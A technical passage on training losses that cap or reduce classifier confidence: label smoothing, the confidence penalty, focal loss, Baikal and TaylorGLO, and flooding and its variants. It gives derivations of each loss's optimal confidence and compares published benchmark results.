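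Label smoothing also affects how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. Suppose the labelled class has its ideal probability of 0.91, but one rival has 0.082 and the other eight have 0.001 each. Cross-entropy is still 0.09, but the smoothed loss is 0.66, compared with 0.50 when all nine have equal probabilities. In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) describe the result as a constant difference, set by ε, between the correct logit and each incorrect one. Ordinary training lets the incorrect logits differ widely from one another.

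### The smoothed loss in terms of logits

Writing each log-probability as log p_k = z_k − log Σ exp(z_j) gives another view of the same loss. The smoothed targets add up to 1, so the loss is

log Σ exp(z_j) − (1 − ε) z_y − ε z̄,

where z̄ is the mean of all K logits. Adding and subtracting ε z_y separates out the ordinary loss:

smoothed loss = cross-entropy + ε (z_y − z̄).

Label smoothing is therefore cross-entropy plus a penalty proportional to how far the labelled logit is above the average logit. The penalty grows linearly with the gap, while cross-entropy cannot fall below zero. In the ten-class example, widening the gap from 4.51 to 9.10 lowers cross-entropy by 0.09 and raises the penalty by 0.41.

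*MaxSup* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this identity to study misclassified examples. Zhou and colleagues split the penalty into a sum over the logits below z_y and a sum over those above it. The sum over the higher logits is negative, and it decreases as the labelled logit falls further below them. Minimising this sum alone would make a mistake worse, and they call it an error-amplification term.

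But the cross-entropy term is stronger. With ten classes and ε = 0.1, the combined loss pushes the labelled logit up by 0.91 − p_y instead of 1 − p_y. When the network makes a mistake, p_y is below a half, so label smoothing weakens the correction without reversing it. The harm to accuracy also looks small in Zhou and colleagues' test on ImageNet. A network trained with only the sum over the lower logits, slightly rescaled, scored 75.98%, compared with 75.91% for ordinary label smoothing.

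### The confidence penalty

Szegedy and colleagues noted that the entropy of the prediction could also measure its distance from uniform, but they had not tried it. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, did. Their idea came from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error and a bonus for high entropy keeps it from settling too early on one course of action. For classification they subtract a multiple of the entropy from the usual loss:

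L = −log p_y − β H(p).

A larger β favours more evenly spread predictions. The entropy has a simple gradient on each logit:

∂H/∂z_i = p_i (−log p_i − H(p)).

The entropy H(p) is the average of −log p_i over the distribution, and −log p_i is small for a likely class. In a confident prediction, the top class has a value below this average, so raising its logit lowers the entropy. The penalty therefore pushes that logit down.

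To find the minimum, write p for the probability of the labelled class and r for the probability of each other class. The other classes all have the same r at the optimum, because the loss treats them alike and is strictly convex in the probabilities. The entropy is then −p log p − (1 − p) log r, and the gradient of the loss on the labelled logit simplifies to

(1 − p) (β p log(p/r) − 1).

This is zero when log(p/r) = 1/(βp), or

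p/r = exp(1/(βp)).

Since r = (1 − p)/(K − 1), the equation has one unknown, and a few numerical steps solve it. For ten classes and β = 1, the loss is lowest when p is about 0.476 and each other class has a probability of about 0.058. At β = 0.1, it is lowest when p is about 0.9996. The loss at that point is only 0.00004 below its value at complete certainty, so in practice the penalty hardly limits confidence.

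The result also depends strongly on the number of classes, as these best probabilities for the labelled class show.

| Method | 10 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Confidence penalty, β = 1 | 0.476 | 0.18 |
| Confidence penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.9996 | 0.97 |

Someone who sets ε to 0.1 therefore knows roughly what confidence to expect on the training data, but someone who sets β also needs to know K. Both of the settings in the table occur in practice. In their searches, Pereyra and colleagues found that β = 1 worked best for MNIST digits and β = 0.1 for CIFAR-10 photographs, both of which have ten classes.

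A weak penalty still lets the network become nearly certain, but it can slow the growth of confidence long before the loss reaches its minimum. The gradient above is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by 1 − βp log(p/r). At β = 0.1 and ten classes, this factor is 0.59 when the labelled class has a probability of 0.91, and 0.33 when the probability is 0.99.

Pereyra and colleagues wanted a penalty that was weak early in training, when fast learning matters most, and strong near the end. They suggested increasing β over time, or penalising only predictions whose entropy is below a threshold Γ. With the correct sign, the thresholded loss is

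L = −log p_y + β max(0, Γ − H(p)).

With ten classes, β = 1 and Γ = 0.5, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy until the labelled class reaches a probability of about 0.91. Beyond that point the penalty outweighs the gain from greater confidence, so the minimum lies at 0.91 instead of 0.476. Early experiments suggested that the threshold speeds up training, but it adds another setting to tune, and Pereyra and colleagues got comparable results without it in most of their experiments.

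### Opposite directions of the KL divergence

Both methods penalise a prediction's distance from the uniform distribution u, but they measure it in opposite directions. The KL divergence is not symmetric, so KL(u, p) and KL(p, u) are generally different numbers. Apart from constants and an overall factor,

label smoothing = cross-entropy + (ε/(1 − ε)) KL(u, p),

confidence penalty = cross-entropy + β KL(p, u).

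The confidence penalty takes this form because KL(p, u) equals log K − H(p), so subtracting entropy is the same as adding the divergence. Both divergences are added to the loss. Pereyra and colleagues describe the label-smoothing term as an addition but print a minus sign before it and before the thresholded penalty. Taken literally, those formulas would reward sharper predictions. *Generalized Entropy Regularization* (Meister, Salesky and Cotterell, 2020) adds both divergences, and *Deep Visual Re-Identification with Confidence* (2019) also adds the label-smoothing term.

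The direction of the KL divergence matters most when the model is nearly certain. KL(u, p) averages log(u_k/p_k) with equal weight on every class, so a single class with a tiny probability can make it very large. KL(p, u) weights each class by its predicted probability, so nearly impossible classes contribute almost nothing, and the divergence never exceeds log K. With ten classes and a probability of 0.91 on the label, the two divergences are almost equal, at 1.85 and 1.80. At 0.999999, KL(u, p) is 12.1, while KL(p, u) is 2.30, just below its maximum.

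For a fair comparison with ten classes, we can set β = 0.244, so that both losses are lowest when the correct class has probability 0.91. As that probability increases to 0.999999, the smoothed loss rises by 0.94 and would keep rising, whereas the loss with the confidence penalty rises by less than 0.03 and levels off. Label smoothing therefore keeps steadily pulling back predictions that are already extremely confident, while the confidence penalty exerts almost no pull on them.

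This also limits how far theory about one method applies to the other. Beck and colleagues analyse convex penalties on the logits, with label smoothing as a special case. They mention entropy penalties as part of the same broad family, but their proofs do not directly cover these penalties, which level off in every direction and so cannot be convex in the logits.

Meister and colleagues place both methods on one scale. They mix the uniform distribution and the prediction in proportions 1 − α and α, then measure how far the entropy of the mixture exceeds the weighted average of the two separate entropies:

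J_α = [H((1 − α)u + αp) − (1 − α)H(u) − αH(p)] / (α(1 − α)).

As α approaches 0 this becomes KL(p, u), the confidence penalty, and as α approaches 1 it becomes KL(u, p), the label-smoothing term. If some class has zero probability, the label-smoothing term is infinite, but the penalty is finite for every α below 1. Meister and colleagues consider this a drawback of label smoothing for models that generate text, which should be able to rule out ungrammatical continuations entirely. A softmax with finite logits never produces an exact zero, so in practice the penalties differ in how strongly they discourage very small probabilities.

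### Methods that resemble a cap

Many other techniques reduce confidence, but not all of them put the minimum of the loss at a finite gap. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) compare nine training objectives and point out that one part of each loss favours a large labelled logit, while another part, or a rescaling of the logits, restrains them. In cross-entropy, log Σ exp(z_j) − z_y, the restraining part is the log of the sum, which is too weak to make the loss rise as the gap grows.

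The table below compares the push on the labelled logit (the negative gradient) for ten classes, with the other nine equally probable. Gradient descent raises the labelled logit when the push is positive and lowers it when the push is negative. The three capped losses are set so that their minimum is where the labelled class has probability 0.91.

| Loss | Push at 0.6 | Push at 0.91 | Push at 0.999 |
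|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.001 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 0.31 | 0 | −0.089 |
| Confidence penalty, β = 0.244 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.001 |
| Squared-logit penalty, weight 0.011 | 0.35 | 0 | −0.18 |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.16 | 0.002 | 0.000000003 |

The squared-logit penalty adds λ(z₁² + … + z_K²) to cross-entropy. This caps confidence because the sum of squares grows without limit, while the possible reduction in cross-entropy is finite. At the minimum, the logits average zero and the gap is (1 − p)K / (2λ(K − 1)). The table also assumes a zero average for the other confidences. For ten classes, a weight of λ = 0.011 puts the labelled class at 0.91, with logits of about 4.06 and −0.45. Adding the same number to every logit changes this penalty, but leaves the probabilities and the other two capped losses unchanged.

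Kornblith and colleagues also tested logit normalisation, which rescales every logit vector to the same length. The fixed length limits the gaps between logits, and so limits confidence. Within that limit, the loss keeps falling as confidence in the correct class rises, so it is lowest at the greatest confidence the length allows.

Focal loss is the easiest method to mistake for a capped loss. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, designed it for finding objects in images, where easy background regions vastly outnumber the objects and dominate the training signal. It multiplies cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the prediction improves:

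L = −(1 − p_y)^γ log p_y.

At γ = 2 and a probability of 0.9, the loss is one hundredth of cross-entropy. Mukhoti and colleagues work out the effect on the gradient, which equals the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

(1 − p)^γ − γ p (1 − p)^(γ−1) log p.

Since log p is negative, both parts of this factor are positive for any p between 0 and 1. Focal loss can therefore shrink the push towards confidence almost to zero but never reverse it, so with a one-hot label the minimum is still at a probability of 1.

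The confusion arises partly because Mukhoti and colleagues prove that focal loss is never smaller than KL(q, p) − γH(p), which for a one-hot label is the confidence-penalty loss with β = γ. However, a loss and its lower bound can have their minima at different predictions. For ten classes and γ = 1, the bound is lowest when the correct class has probability 0.476, while the focal loss is lowest when that probability is 1.

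Focal loss places no cap on confidence for an example with a single fixed label, but it can lower confidence substantially when identical inputs carry different labels. *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (2020) proves that minimising focal loss does not generally recover the true class probabilities, and that the estimates can be too high or too low. Suppose there are two classes and 80% of identical inputs belong to the first. The average loss is lowest when the predicted probability of the first class is 0.80 for cross-entropy, 0.77 for label smoothing with ε = 0.1, and about 0.63 for focal loss with γ = 2.

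Weight decay also produces a finite optimum, but for the whole network's weights rather than for each example's output. Beck and colleagues stress that it ties the examples together through the total size of the weights, so the loss no longer splits into one term per example, each with its own minimum. Consider a linear classifier with two classes whose weight vector has length 1. Correctly classified inputs at distances of 1, 5 and 10 from the boundary have confidences of 0.73, 0.993 and 0.99995. Weight decay can shrink all three logits, but their ratios stay the same unless the boundary moves. Label smoothing with ε = 0.1 gives all three inputs the same target logit of 2.94, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.95.

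The effect of weight decay also depends on the architecture. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which standardises the signals inside the network and then multiplies them by learned scales. Kornblith and colleagues note that if those scales are exempt from weight decay, extra decay on the last layer no longer limits the logits directly, although it still affects training.

Temperature scaling, applied after training, keeps a gap of 20 four times as large as a gap of 5 and doesn't change any predicted class. A capped loss pulls both gaps towards the same finite value during training, which changes the network's weights and can change the predicted classes.

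## Training losses that rise near the correct answer: Baikal and flooding

Researchers designed label smoothing and the confidence penalty to limit confidence. Baikal came from a search that rewarded only accuracy on validation images, yet it limits confidence far more strongly than the usual settings of label smoothing. Flooding keeps the ordinary loss function but reverses the direction of training whenever the average training loss falls below a chosen level.

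### Evolving a loss function

Gonzalez and Miikkulainen searched for loss functions with genetic programming, which repeatedly recombines parts of the best formulas and adds random changes. They built the formulas from the label's value for a class, the predicted probability of that class, the numbers 1 and −1, the four arithmetic operations, logarithms, squares and square roots. The search started from random formulas, with 80 in each generation. The best six carried over unchanged to the next generation, and most of the others came from swapping parts between two parent formulas.

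The researchers scored each formula by using it as the loss for a small image network, training the network on MNIST digits for 2,000 steps and measuring its accuracy on validation images. These short runs saved computing time and favoured formulas that help a network learn quickly. One run of the search produced Baikal, named after Lake Baikal because its graph for two classes resembles the lake bed. The researchers then used a second search to tune the formula's numerical coefficients and called the result BaikalCMA. After 2,000 steps, validation accuracy was 97.00% with cross-entropy, 98.38% with Baikal and 99.02% with BaikalCMA.

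### Where Baikal is lowest

Write q_k for the label's value for class k and p_k for the predicted probability. Baikal is

L = −(1/K) Σ_k (log p_k − q_k/p_k).

With a one-hot label, only the labelled class y keeps its second term, which leaves

L = (1/K) (1/p_y − Σ_k log p_k).

The term 1/p_y falls as the labelled class gains probability. The sum also includes −log p_k for every other class, which grows without limit as p_k approaches zero. A nearly certain prediction therefore has a very high loss even when it is right.

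For two classes, the Baikal loss is proportional to 1/p − log p − log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the labelled class. Its slope is −1/p² − 1/p + 1/(1 − p). Setting the slope to zero and multiplying by p²(1 − p) gives 2p² = 1, so the minimum is at p = 1/√2, or about 0.71. Gonzalez and Miikkulainen give the same value. BaikalCMA puts more weight on the 1/p term, which moves the minimum to about 0.77.

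Their analysis covers two classes, but MNIST has ten, so the derivation below extends it to K classes. As with the confidence penalty, the wrong classes are equally probable at the minimum, so each has probability (1 − p)/(K − 1). The slope of the loss with respect to p is then proportional to −1/p² − 1/p + (K − 1)/(1 − p), which is zero when Kp² = 1. The loss is therefore lowest when the labelled class has probability 1/√K.

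With ten classes, the loss is at its minimum when the right class has probability 0.316 and each other class has 0.076. The right class still has the highest probability, because at the minimum its probability is √K + 1 times that of each other class, for any number of classes K. For BaikalCMA, the same steps give 0.39 for the right class and 0.07 for each other class.

The push on the labelled logit simplifies to 1/(K p_y) − p_y, which doesn't depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. The table compares this push with the one from cross-entropy for ten classes, with the other nine equally probable.

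| Probability of the labelled class | Cross-entropy | Push under cross-entropy | Baikal | Push under Baikal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 | 12.45 | 9.99 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 3.30 | 0.90 |
| 0.316 | 1.15 | 0.68 | 2.75 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 3.02 | −0.43 |
| 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 4.26 | −0.80 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 8.29 | −0.90 |

A correct prediction with probability 0.91 has a higher Baikal loss than a uniform guess. At 0.999, the push away from the label is ten times as strong as under label smoothing with ε = 0.1. Baikal also pushes much harder on examples that the network gets badly wrong than cross-entropy does, whose push never exceeds 1. Because Baikal's push has no upper limit, a single mislabelled image could dominate a training step.

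Baikal is closely related to label smoothing. Since −(1/K) Σ log p_k equals log K + KL(u, p), where u is the uniform distribution, the loss can be written as

L = log K + KL(u, p) + 1/(K p_y).

The middle term is the label-smoothing penalty. With ε = 0.1, label smoothing adds this penalty to cross-entropy with a weight of 0.11. Baikal gives it a weight of 1 and replaces cross-entropy with a reciprocal, which is why Baikal's target confidence is so low.

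A model trained with Baikal does not estimate probabilities well. Suppose again that there are two classes and 80% of identical inputs belong to the first. Baikal's average loss is lowest when the model gives the first class a probability of 0.61. The model still predicts the more common class, because the probabilities that minimise the average loss always rank the classes by their true frequencies.

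### How well Baikal works

For their main test, Gonzalez and Miikkulainen trained ten MNIST networks with each loss for 20,000 steps. Cross-entropy gave a mean test accuracy of 98.99%, or about 101 mistakes on the 10,000 test images. Baikal gave 99.33%, or about 67 mistakes, and BaikalCMA gave 99.47%, or about 53. Both improvements were far larger than the variation between runs would explain.

They also trained five networks with each loss on each of several smaller portions of MNIST. The advantage over cross-entropy grew as the training set shrank, which they interpret as a sign of less overfitting. The comparison is less reliable at the smallest size, 5% of the data, because training with cross-entropy often failed for numerical reasons and they repeated it until five networks finished.

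In a third test they applied Baikal, unchanged, to CIFAR-10 photographs. It beat cross-entropy at every length of training they tried, and by more in the shorter runs. This shows that the formula is useful beyond the digits on which it evolved. However, if its main benefit were to prevent overfitting, one might expect the advantage to grow with longer training. Faster learning explains the pattern at least as well, and the search had selected for faster learning.

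BaikalCMA may train faster partly because it takes larger steps. At the start of training, when all ten classes are roughly equally probable, its gradient with respect to the labelled logit is about five times that of cross-entropy. Gonzalez and Miikkulainen report a single learning rate, 0.01, for the MNIST experiments, so a comparison with cross-entropy at a higher learning rate would have been useful. Plain Baikal has the same initial gradient as cross-entropy on that logit, so this objection does not apply to it at the start.

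The evidence for regularisation is indirect. Gonzalez and Miikkulainen plotted the test-set outputs of a cross-entropy network and a BaikalCMA network, and BaikalCMA had moved the outputs away from 0 and 1. The histogram closely resembled the one Pereyra and colleagues had obtained with the confidence penalty. This result confirms that the loss limits confidence, as its formula implies, but does not show that limited confidence caused the gain in accuracy. The networks were small and the tasks easy, since Gonzalez and Miikkulainen were not trying to match the best available accuracy.

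### Pull towards the label and push away from it

In *Effective Regularization Through Loss-Function Metalearning*, Gonzalez and Miikkulainen (2021) tried to explain why such losses work. They studied TaylorGLO, which succeeded their first search and describes each loss as a polynomial in the label and the predicted probability. An evolutionary search tunes the eight coefficients that affect training in the version they used. Unlike Baikal, a polynomial stays finite at probabilities of 0 and 1.

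Their analysis separates the part of each training step that depends on the loss from the part that depends on the network. A weight changes by

learning rate × (1/K) Σ_k γ_k × (the change in p_k per unit change in the weight).

The coefficient γ_k shows how strongly the loss tries to raise the probability of class k:

| Loss | γ_k |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | q_k/p_k |
| Mean squared error | 2(q_k − p_k) |
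| Baikal | 1/p_k + q_k/p_k² |

Under cross-entropy, the coefficient is zero for every wrong class, so nothing opposes an increase in the labelled class's probability. Under Baikal, the coefficient is positive for every class, but the probabilities sum to 1 and cannot all increase, so the outcome depends on which coefficients are larger.

One of their theorems states that zero training error, meaning predicted probabilities that exactly equal the one-hot label, does not attract a network trained with Baikal. If the wrong classes share the remaining probability equally, each has a coefficient of (K − 1)/(1 − p), which grows without limit as p approaches 1, while the labelled class's coefficient approaches only 2. When p is close enough to 1, a small training step therefore moves probability back to the wrong classes. A network trained with Baikal can still classify every training image correctly,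 with a confidence of about 0.316 on each.

Some of the signs in the paper conflict with its own formulas. At the start of training, when every class has probability 1/K, the mean-squared-error coefficient is 2 − 2/K for the labelled class and −2/K for the others. The paper prints both with the opposite sign. It also says that Baikal lowers the labelled class's probability at this point, although the coefficients, K + K² for the labelled class and K for the others, raise it. In places the paper reverses the effect on entropy. Fitting the label actually lowers a prediction's entropy, and pushing away from the label raises it.

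A more serious slip affects their formula for the strength of the pull on a single example. If the wrong classes are equally probable, the push on the labelled logit is proportional to

p(1 − p)(γ_label − γ_other).

The labelled class therefore gains probability exactly when its coefficient is larger. For Baikal, this happens when the class's probability is below 1/√K, which matches the minimum derived above. But the published proof flips the sign of one term from one line to the next, and the error carries into the final formula. The formula is still correct for cross-entropy, where that term is zero. For Baikal with ten classes, the error changes the probability at which the loss stops raising the labelled class's probability and starts lowering it from 0.32 to 0.26.

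The effect is much larger for the TaylorGLO loss evolved for CIFAR-10. With the published coefficients, the faulty formula gives a turning point of about 0.52, but the corrected condition gives about 0.11. At that point each wrong class has a probability of about 0.10, so the loss starts to rise when the right class is only slightly ahead.

This affects their most direct evidence, a plot of the pull on individual training images. They trained one CIFAR-10 network with cross-entropy and another with a TaylorGLO loss, and calculated the pull on 500 random images in each epoch. Cross-entropy pulled every image towards its label throughout training. The TaylorGLO loss appeared to pull strongly at first and later to push most images away. Because the calculation used the faulty formula, the size of the early pull and the time when it reversed are unreliable. The contrast with cross-entropy still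 holds after the correction, because the TaylorGLO loss pushes against confident correct predictions and cross-entropy never does.

They also prove that for every TaylorGLO loss with label smoothing, another TaylorGLO loss without it has the same effect on training. The search can therefore find a loss that has the effect of label smoothing without changing the labels.

### When a plotted training loss rises

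Training loss still falls over time with Baikal, even though Baikal rises as a correct prediction becomes more confident. For a small learning rate η, one step of gradient descent changes a loss L by approximately −η‖∇L‖², where ∇L is the gradient with respect to the weights. This change is never positive, so small steps on the full training set do not increase the loss. A ten-class network trained with Baikal starts near a uniform prediction, with a loss of about 3.30, and moves down towards 2.75. The steep rise in the loss at high confidence keeps the network from becoming even more confident.

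Some plotted curves do rise, however, and one reason is that a step can overshoot the minimum. Suppose a model trained with Baikal gives an example's correct class a probability of 0.05 and splits the rest equally among the other nine classes, and gradient descent adjusts the logits directly. The loss is 4.32. A step with a learning rate of 0.5 raises the probability to 0.13 and lowers the loss to 3.05. With a learning rate of 3, the probability jumps to 0.97, far past the minimum, and the loss rises to 5.31. In a real network all the examples share the same weights, so a step that lowers the loss on one batch can also push examples outside that batch past their minimum.

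The plotted loss may also differ from the loss that training minimises. Suppose engineers train a network with cross-entropy, then continue with Baikal. As the confidence of a correct prediction falls from 0.99 to 0.316, its Baikal loss falls from 6.22 to 2.75, but its cross-entropy rises from 0.01 to 1.15. A plot of cross-entropy would suggest that training had gone wrong. If they train with cross-entropy and plot Baikal, the plotted loss can likewise rise while the training loss falls. The held-out loss that Soudry and colleagues observed rises for a different reason. It uses the same loss function as training but is measured on new examples.

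A third possibility is that engineers change the loss during training. With ten classes and a correct prediction at 0.999, raising ε from 0 to 0.1 lifts the smoothed loss from 0.001 to 0.82, even though the prediction hasn't changed. With the confidence penalty, the loss can jump up or down, depending on how the penalty is written. For a correct prediction at 0.91, raising β from 0 to 1 lowers the loss from 0.09 to −0.41 if the code subtracts the entropy, but raises it to 1.90 if the code adds the equivalent KL(p, u). The two versions differ only by the constant β log K.

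Finally, a training method can raise the ordinary loss on purpose, and flooding does this.

### Flooding

Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2020), in *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?*, proposed flooding to stop the training loss from approaching zero. If J is the average training loss and b is a small positive number, the flood level, the new objective is

|J − b| + b.

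When the training loss J is above the flood level b, the flooded objective equals J and training proceeds as usual. When J is below b, the objective equals 2b − J, so minimising it raises J. J therefore first falls to b and then repeatedly rises and falls around it, even when each step lowers the flooded objective.

The change takes one line of code, which applies the formula to each mini-batch, the small group of examples used for one training step. Training can therefore raise the loss on a batch whose loss is below b, even while the average loss over the whole training set is still above b. The average of the batch objectives is never smaller than the objective computed on the whole training set, so training minimises an upper bound on that objective.

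Ishida and colleagues first tested flooding on three artificial two-class problems with 100 or 200 training examples each. They flipped 1%, 5% or 10% of the labels, trained for 500 epochs and chose b by validation accuracy. The table gives the average test accuracy over ten trials, both at the last epoch and with early stopping by validation accuracy.

| Data | Labels flipped | Last epoch, ordinary | Last epoch, flooding | Early stopping, ordinary | Early stopping, flooding |
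|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Gaussians | 1% | 90.52% | 92.13% | 90.41% | 92.13% |
| Two Gaussians | 10% | 78.44% | 83.59% | 81.09% | 83.87% |
| Spiral | 1% | 97.72% | 98.72% | 97.72% | 98.26% |
| Spiral | 10% | 82.38% | 87.64% | 84.48% | 88.01% |
| Sinusoid | 1% | 94.62% | 94.66% | 94.52% | 95.42% |
| Sinusoid | 10% | 78.47% | 85.78% | 83.88% | 85.10% |

Flooding helped most when many labels were wrong and training ran to the end. On the sinusoid data with 10% of labels flipped, early stopping reduced flooding's advantage from 7.3 percentage points to 1.2. On the Gaussian data at the last epoch, the best flood level rose with the noise, from 0.17 to 0.32. This makes sense, because even an ideal classifier has a higher loss when more labels are random.

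The gains on standard image datasets were smaller. At the last epoch, flooding raised accuracy from 98.45% to 98.76% on MNIST and from 92.38% to 92.78% on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. For a 44-layer network on CIFAR-10 with data augmentation (randomly cropped and flipped training images) and a falling learning rate, it raised accuracy from 88.05% to 89.61%. Without those two additions, flooding lowered accuracy from 75.38% to 75.31%. The best result on every dataset used flooding, but these are single accuracies with no measure of variation, and several of the differences are only a few tenths of a point.

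Flooding often changed the test loss more visibly than it changed accuracy. On most datasets, the test loss fell, rose, and then fell again once the training loss reached the flood level. At the chosen level, the networks usually still classified every training image correctly, so flooding kept the training loss from nearing zero but did not stop the networks from memorising the training images.

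Ishida and colleagues also prove that flooding can improve an estimate of a classifier's true average loss. Suppose that loss is 0.3 and the flood level is 0.2, but a lucky training sample gives an average of 0.05. The flooded value is |0.05 − 0.2| + 0.2 = 0.35, which is much closer to 0.3. The theorem holds whenever the flood level is no higher than the true loss. But it applies to the estimate for a fixed classifier, and does not show that training with the flooded objective finds a better classifier.

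### The average and the single example

Flooding controls only the average loss. *iFlood* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with two models, one with a loss of b on every training example and the other with a loss of 0 on half of them and 2b on the rest. Both average b, so flooding does not favour either. With two classes and b = 0.5, the first model gives every correct label a probability of 0.61 and so classifies every example correctly. The second gives the correct label a probability of 1 on half of the examples but only 0.37 on the rest, which it misclassifies.

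Xie and colleagues do not expect training to produce such an extreme case. But when they trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with a flood level of 0.03, the losses on many individual images were far from 0.03. Plain flooding sets no best confidence for a single example, so it is not a capped loss.

Flooding also restrains the most confident predictions very weakly. When it reverses the cross-entropy gradient, the push on the labelled logit becomes −(1 − p_y), where p_y is the predicted probability of the label. This push is −0.001 when p_y is 0.999, −0.4 when it is 0.6, and −0.95 for a misclassified example with p_y of 0.05. Measured at the logits, the steps that raise the loss therefore mostly undo progress on the examples whose labels have the lowest predicted probability.

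Xie and colleagues' alternative, iFlood, applies the same formula to each example's loss L_i before averaging:

(1/N) Σ_i (|L_i − b| + b),

where N is the number of training examples. With cross-entropy, each term is lowest when the labelled class has a probability of exp(−b), so iFlood is a capped loss. For ten classes, b = 0.094 puts this at 0.91, the same target as label smoothing with ε = 0.1, but iFlood doesn't specify how the other classes should share the rest. Its penalty for excess confidence is mild, because an example's loss can rise by at most b above the minimum. Flooding and iFlood coincide when each batch contains only one example.

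Holland and Nakatani (2023), in *Soft ascent-descent as a stable and flexible alternative to flooding*, also set the threshold for each example, but replace the abrupt change of direction with a gradual one. Their method, SoftAD, multiplies an example's gradient by

(L_i − b) / √((L_i − b)² + 1).

The multiplier is close to 1 for an example with a very high loss, zero at the threshold and negative below it. Cross-entropy is never negative, so at a threshold of 0.05 the multiplier cannot fall below about −0.05. At such low thresholds, SoftAD therefore barely pushes confident examples back, and mainly gives more weight to badly fitted examples than to well-fitted ones.

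They compared SoftAD with ordinary training, flooding and sharpness-aware minimisation. Sharpness-aware minimisation favours weights around which the loss is flat, and needs about twice the computation of ordinary training. All four methods reached similar accuracy on four image datasets, but SoftAD had the lowest test loss. The next table shows how far the test loss exceeded the training loss after the final epoch.

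| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.265 | 7.603 | 0.762 |
| Flooding | 1.239 | 3.114 | 0.436 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 1.512 | 3.672 | 0.493 |
| SoftAD | 1.168 | 2.701 | 0.362 |

Keeping the training loss above zero automatically narrows this gap, but that can explain only a small part of the difference. The average threshold for flooding on CIFAR-10 was 0.05, while the gap shrank by about 2, so most of the improvement must come from a lower test loss. SoftAD also produced the smallest weights, although its objective does not penalise their size.

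A single threshold for all examples has another drawback, since some images are easy and others are ambiguous or mislabelled. AdaFlood, which Bae, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *AdaFlood*, introduced, gives each training example its own flood level. It estimates how hard an example is with auxiliary networks that keep the example out of at least part of their training. If such a network gives the label a probability of a, the flood level is

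−log((1 − γ)a + γ),

where γ is a setting between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.5, an easy image with a = 0.98 gets a flood level of 0.01, so the main network can become 99% confident. A probably mislabelled image with a = 0.02 gets a level of 0.67, and its best probability is only 0.51. Without the correction by γ, the method would train the main network to repeat the auxiliary network's mistakes.

Bae and colleagues compared the methods using an 18-layer network, weight decay and early stopping. They used validation data to choose the settings and averaged the test accuracy over three runs.

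| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.07% | 90.35% | 61.49% |
| Flooding | 96.13% | 90.09% | 60.96% |
| iFlood | 96.05% | 90.57% | 61.63% |
| AdaFlood | 96.16% | 90.82% | 62.31% |

Plain flooding was no better than ordinary training here, and on CIFAR-100 it was worse. AdaFlood was the best on all three datasets, although its lead on SVHN was negligible. In separate tests on CIFAR-10 with deliberately wrong labels, iFlood and AdaFlood clearly beat ordinary training, and AdaFlood also beat iFlood when more than half of the labels were wrong. These results and those of Ishida and colleagues suggest that flooding methods are most useful when the labels are noisy. The evidence that the original method helps with clean images and well-tuned training is weak.

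### Two meanings of implicit regularisation

Gonzalez and Miikkulainen attribute Baikal's success to "implicit regularisation", meaning that the formula discourages overfitting even though nobody added a regularisation term to it. But the penalty on confidence is visible once the loss is rewritten as log K + KL(u, p) + 1/(K p_y). The regularisation is implicit only in that nobody designed the search to find such a penalty.

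In learning theory, the phrase usually refers to the bias of an optimiser. When many sets of weights fit the training data equally well, the training method determines which of them the network reaches. For example, Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent on linear classifiers tends towards the maximum-margin boundary. *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning* (Karakida, Takase and colleagues, 2022) describes another example in a simple model that predicts numbers. Gradient descent tends to find solutions with a small sum of squared coefficients if the model's weights start large, and solutions with a small sum of absolute values, which tend to use fewer inputs, if they start small.

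A capped loss changes which predictions minimise the loss, regardless of the optimiser. An optimiser's bias affects which weights training selects among those that produce these predictions, without changing the predictions themselves. Both effects can occur in the same network, so training with Baikal does not remove the optimiser's bias.

Flooding involves both kinds of effect. The objective is an explicit change to the loss, but every set of weights with an average loss of exactly b minimises it. Which of these the network reaches depends on the path that training takes. Karakida and colleagues show that the alternating steps favour places where the gradient is small. Suppose a downward step takes the weights from w to w₁, just below the flood level, and the next step goes up. With g(w) for the gradient of the ordinary loss, the two steps together give

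w₂ = w − η(g(w) − g(w₁)) ≈ w − (η²/2) ∇‖g(w)‖².

The two steps nearly cancel, leaving a small step that reduces the squared length of the gradient. The flooded objective has no term for the gradient's length, so this part of the regularisation is implicit, arising from the optimiser's steps.

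## How a finite target changes the classifier that is learned

Shrinking all the logits by the same factor, as temperature scaling does, leaves accuracy unchanged. A capped loss can therefore improve a linear classifier's accuracy only by changing the direction of the weights, which turns the decision boundary. In a deep network, it can also change the features, which are the outputs of the last hidden layer. Researchers understand the effect on a linear boundary far better than the effect on learned features.

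### Clustering instead of a wide margin

A small example shows how capping confidence can rotate the decision boundary. Each input has two coordinates. The first is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the second is noise unrelated to the class. The classifier predicts the sign of w·x. If we flip the sign of every input in the −1 class, the logit z = w·x is positive exactly when the prediction is right, so we can treat both classes alike. Suppose the three training examples, after flipping, are (1, 0.5), (1, 1) and (1, 3).

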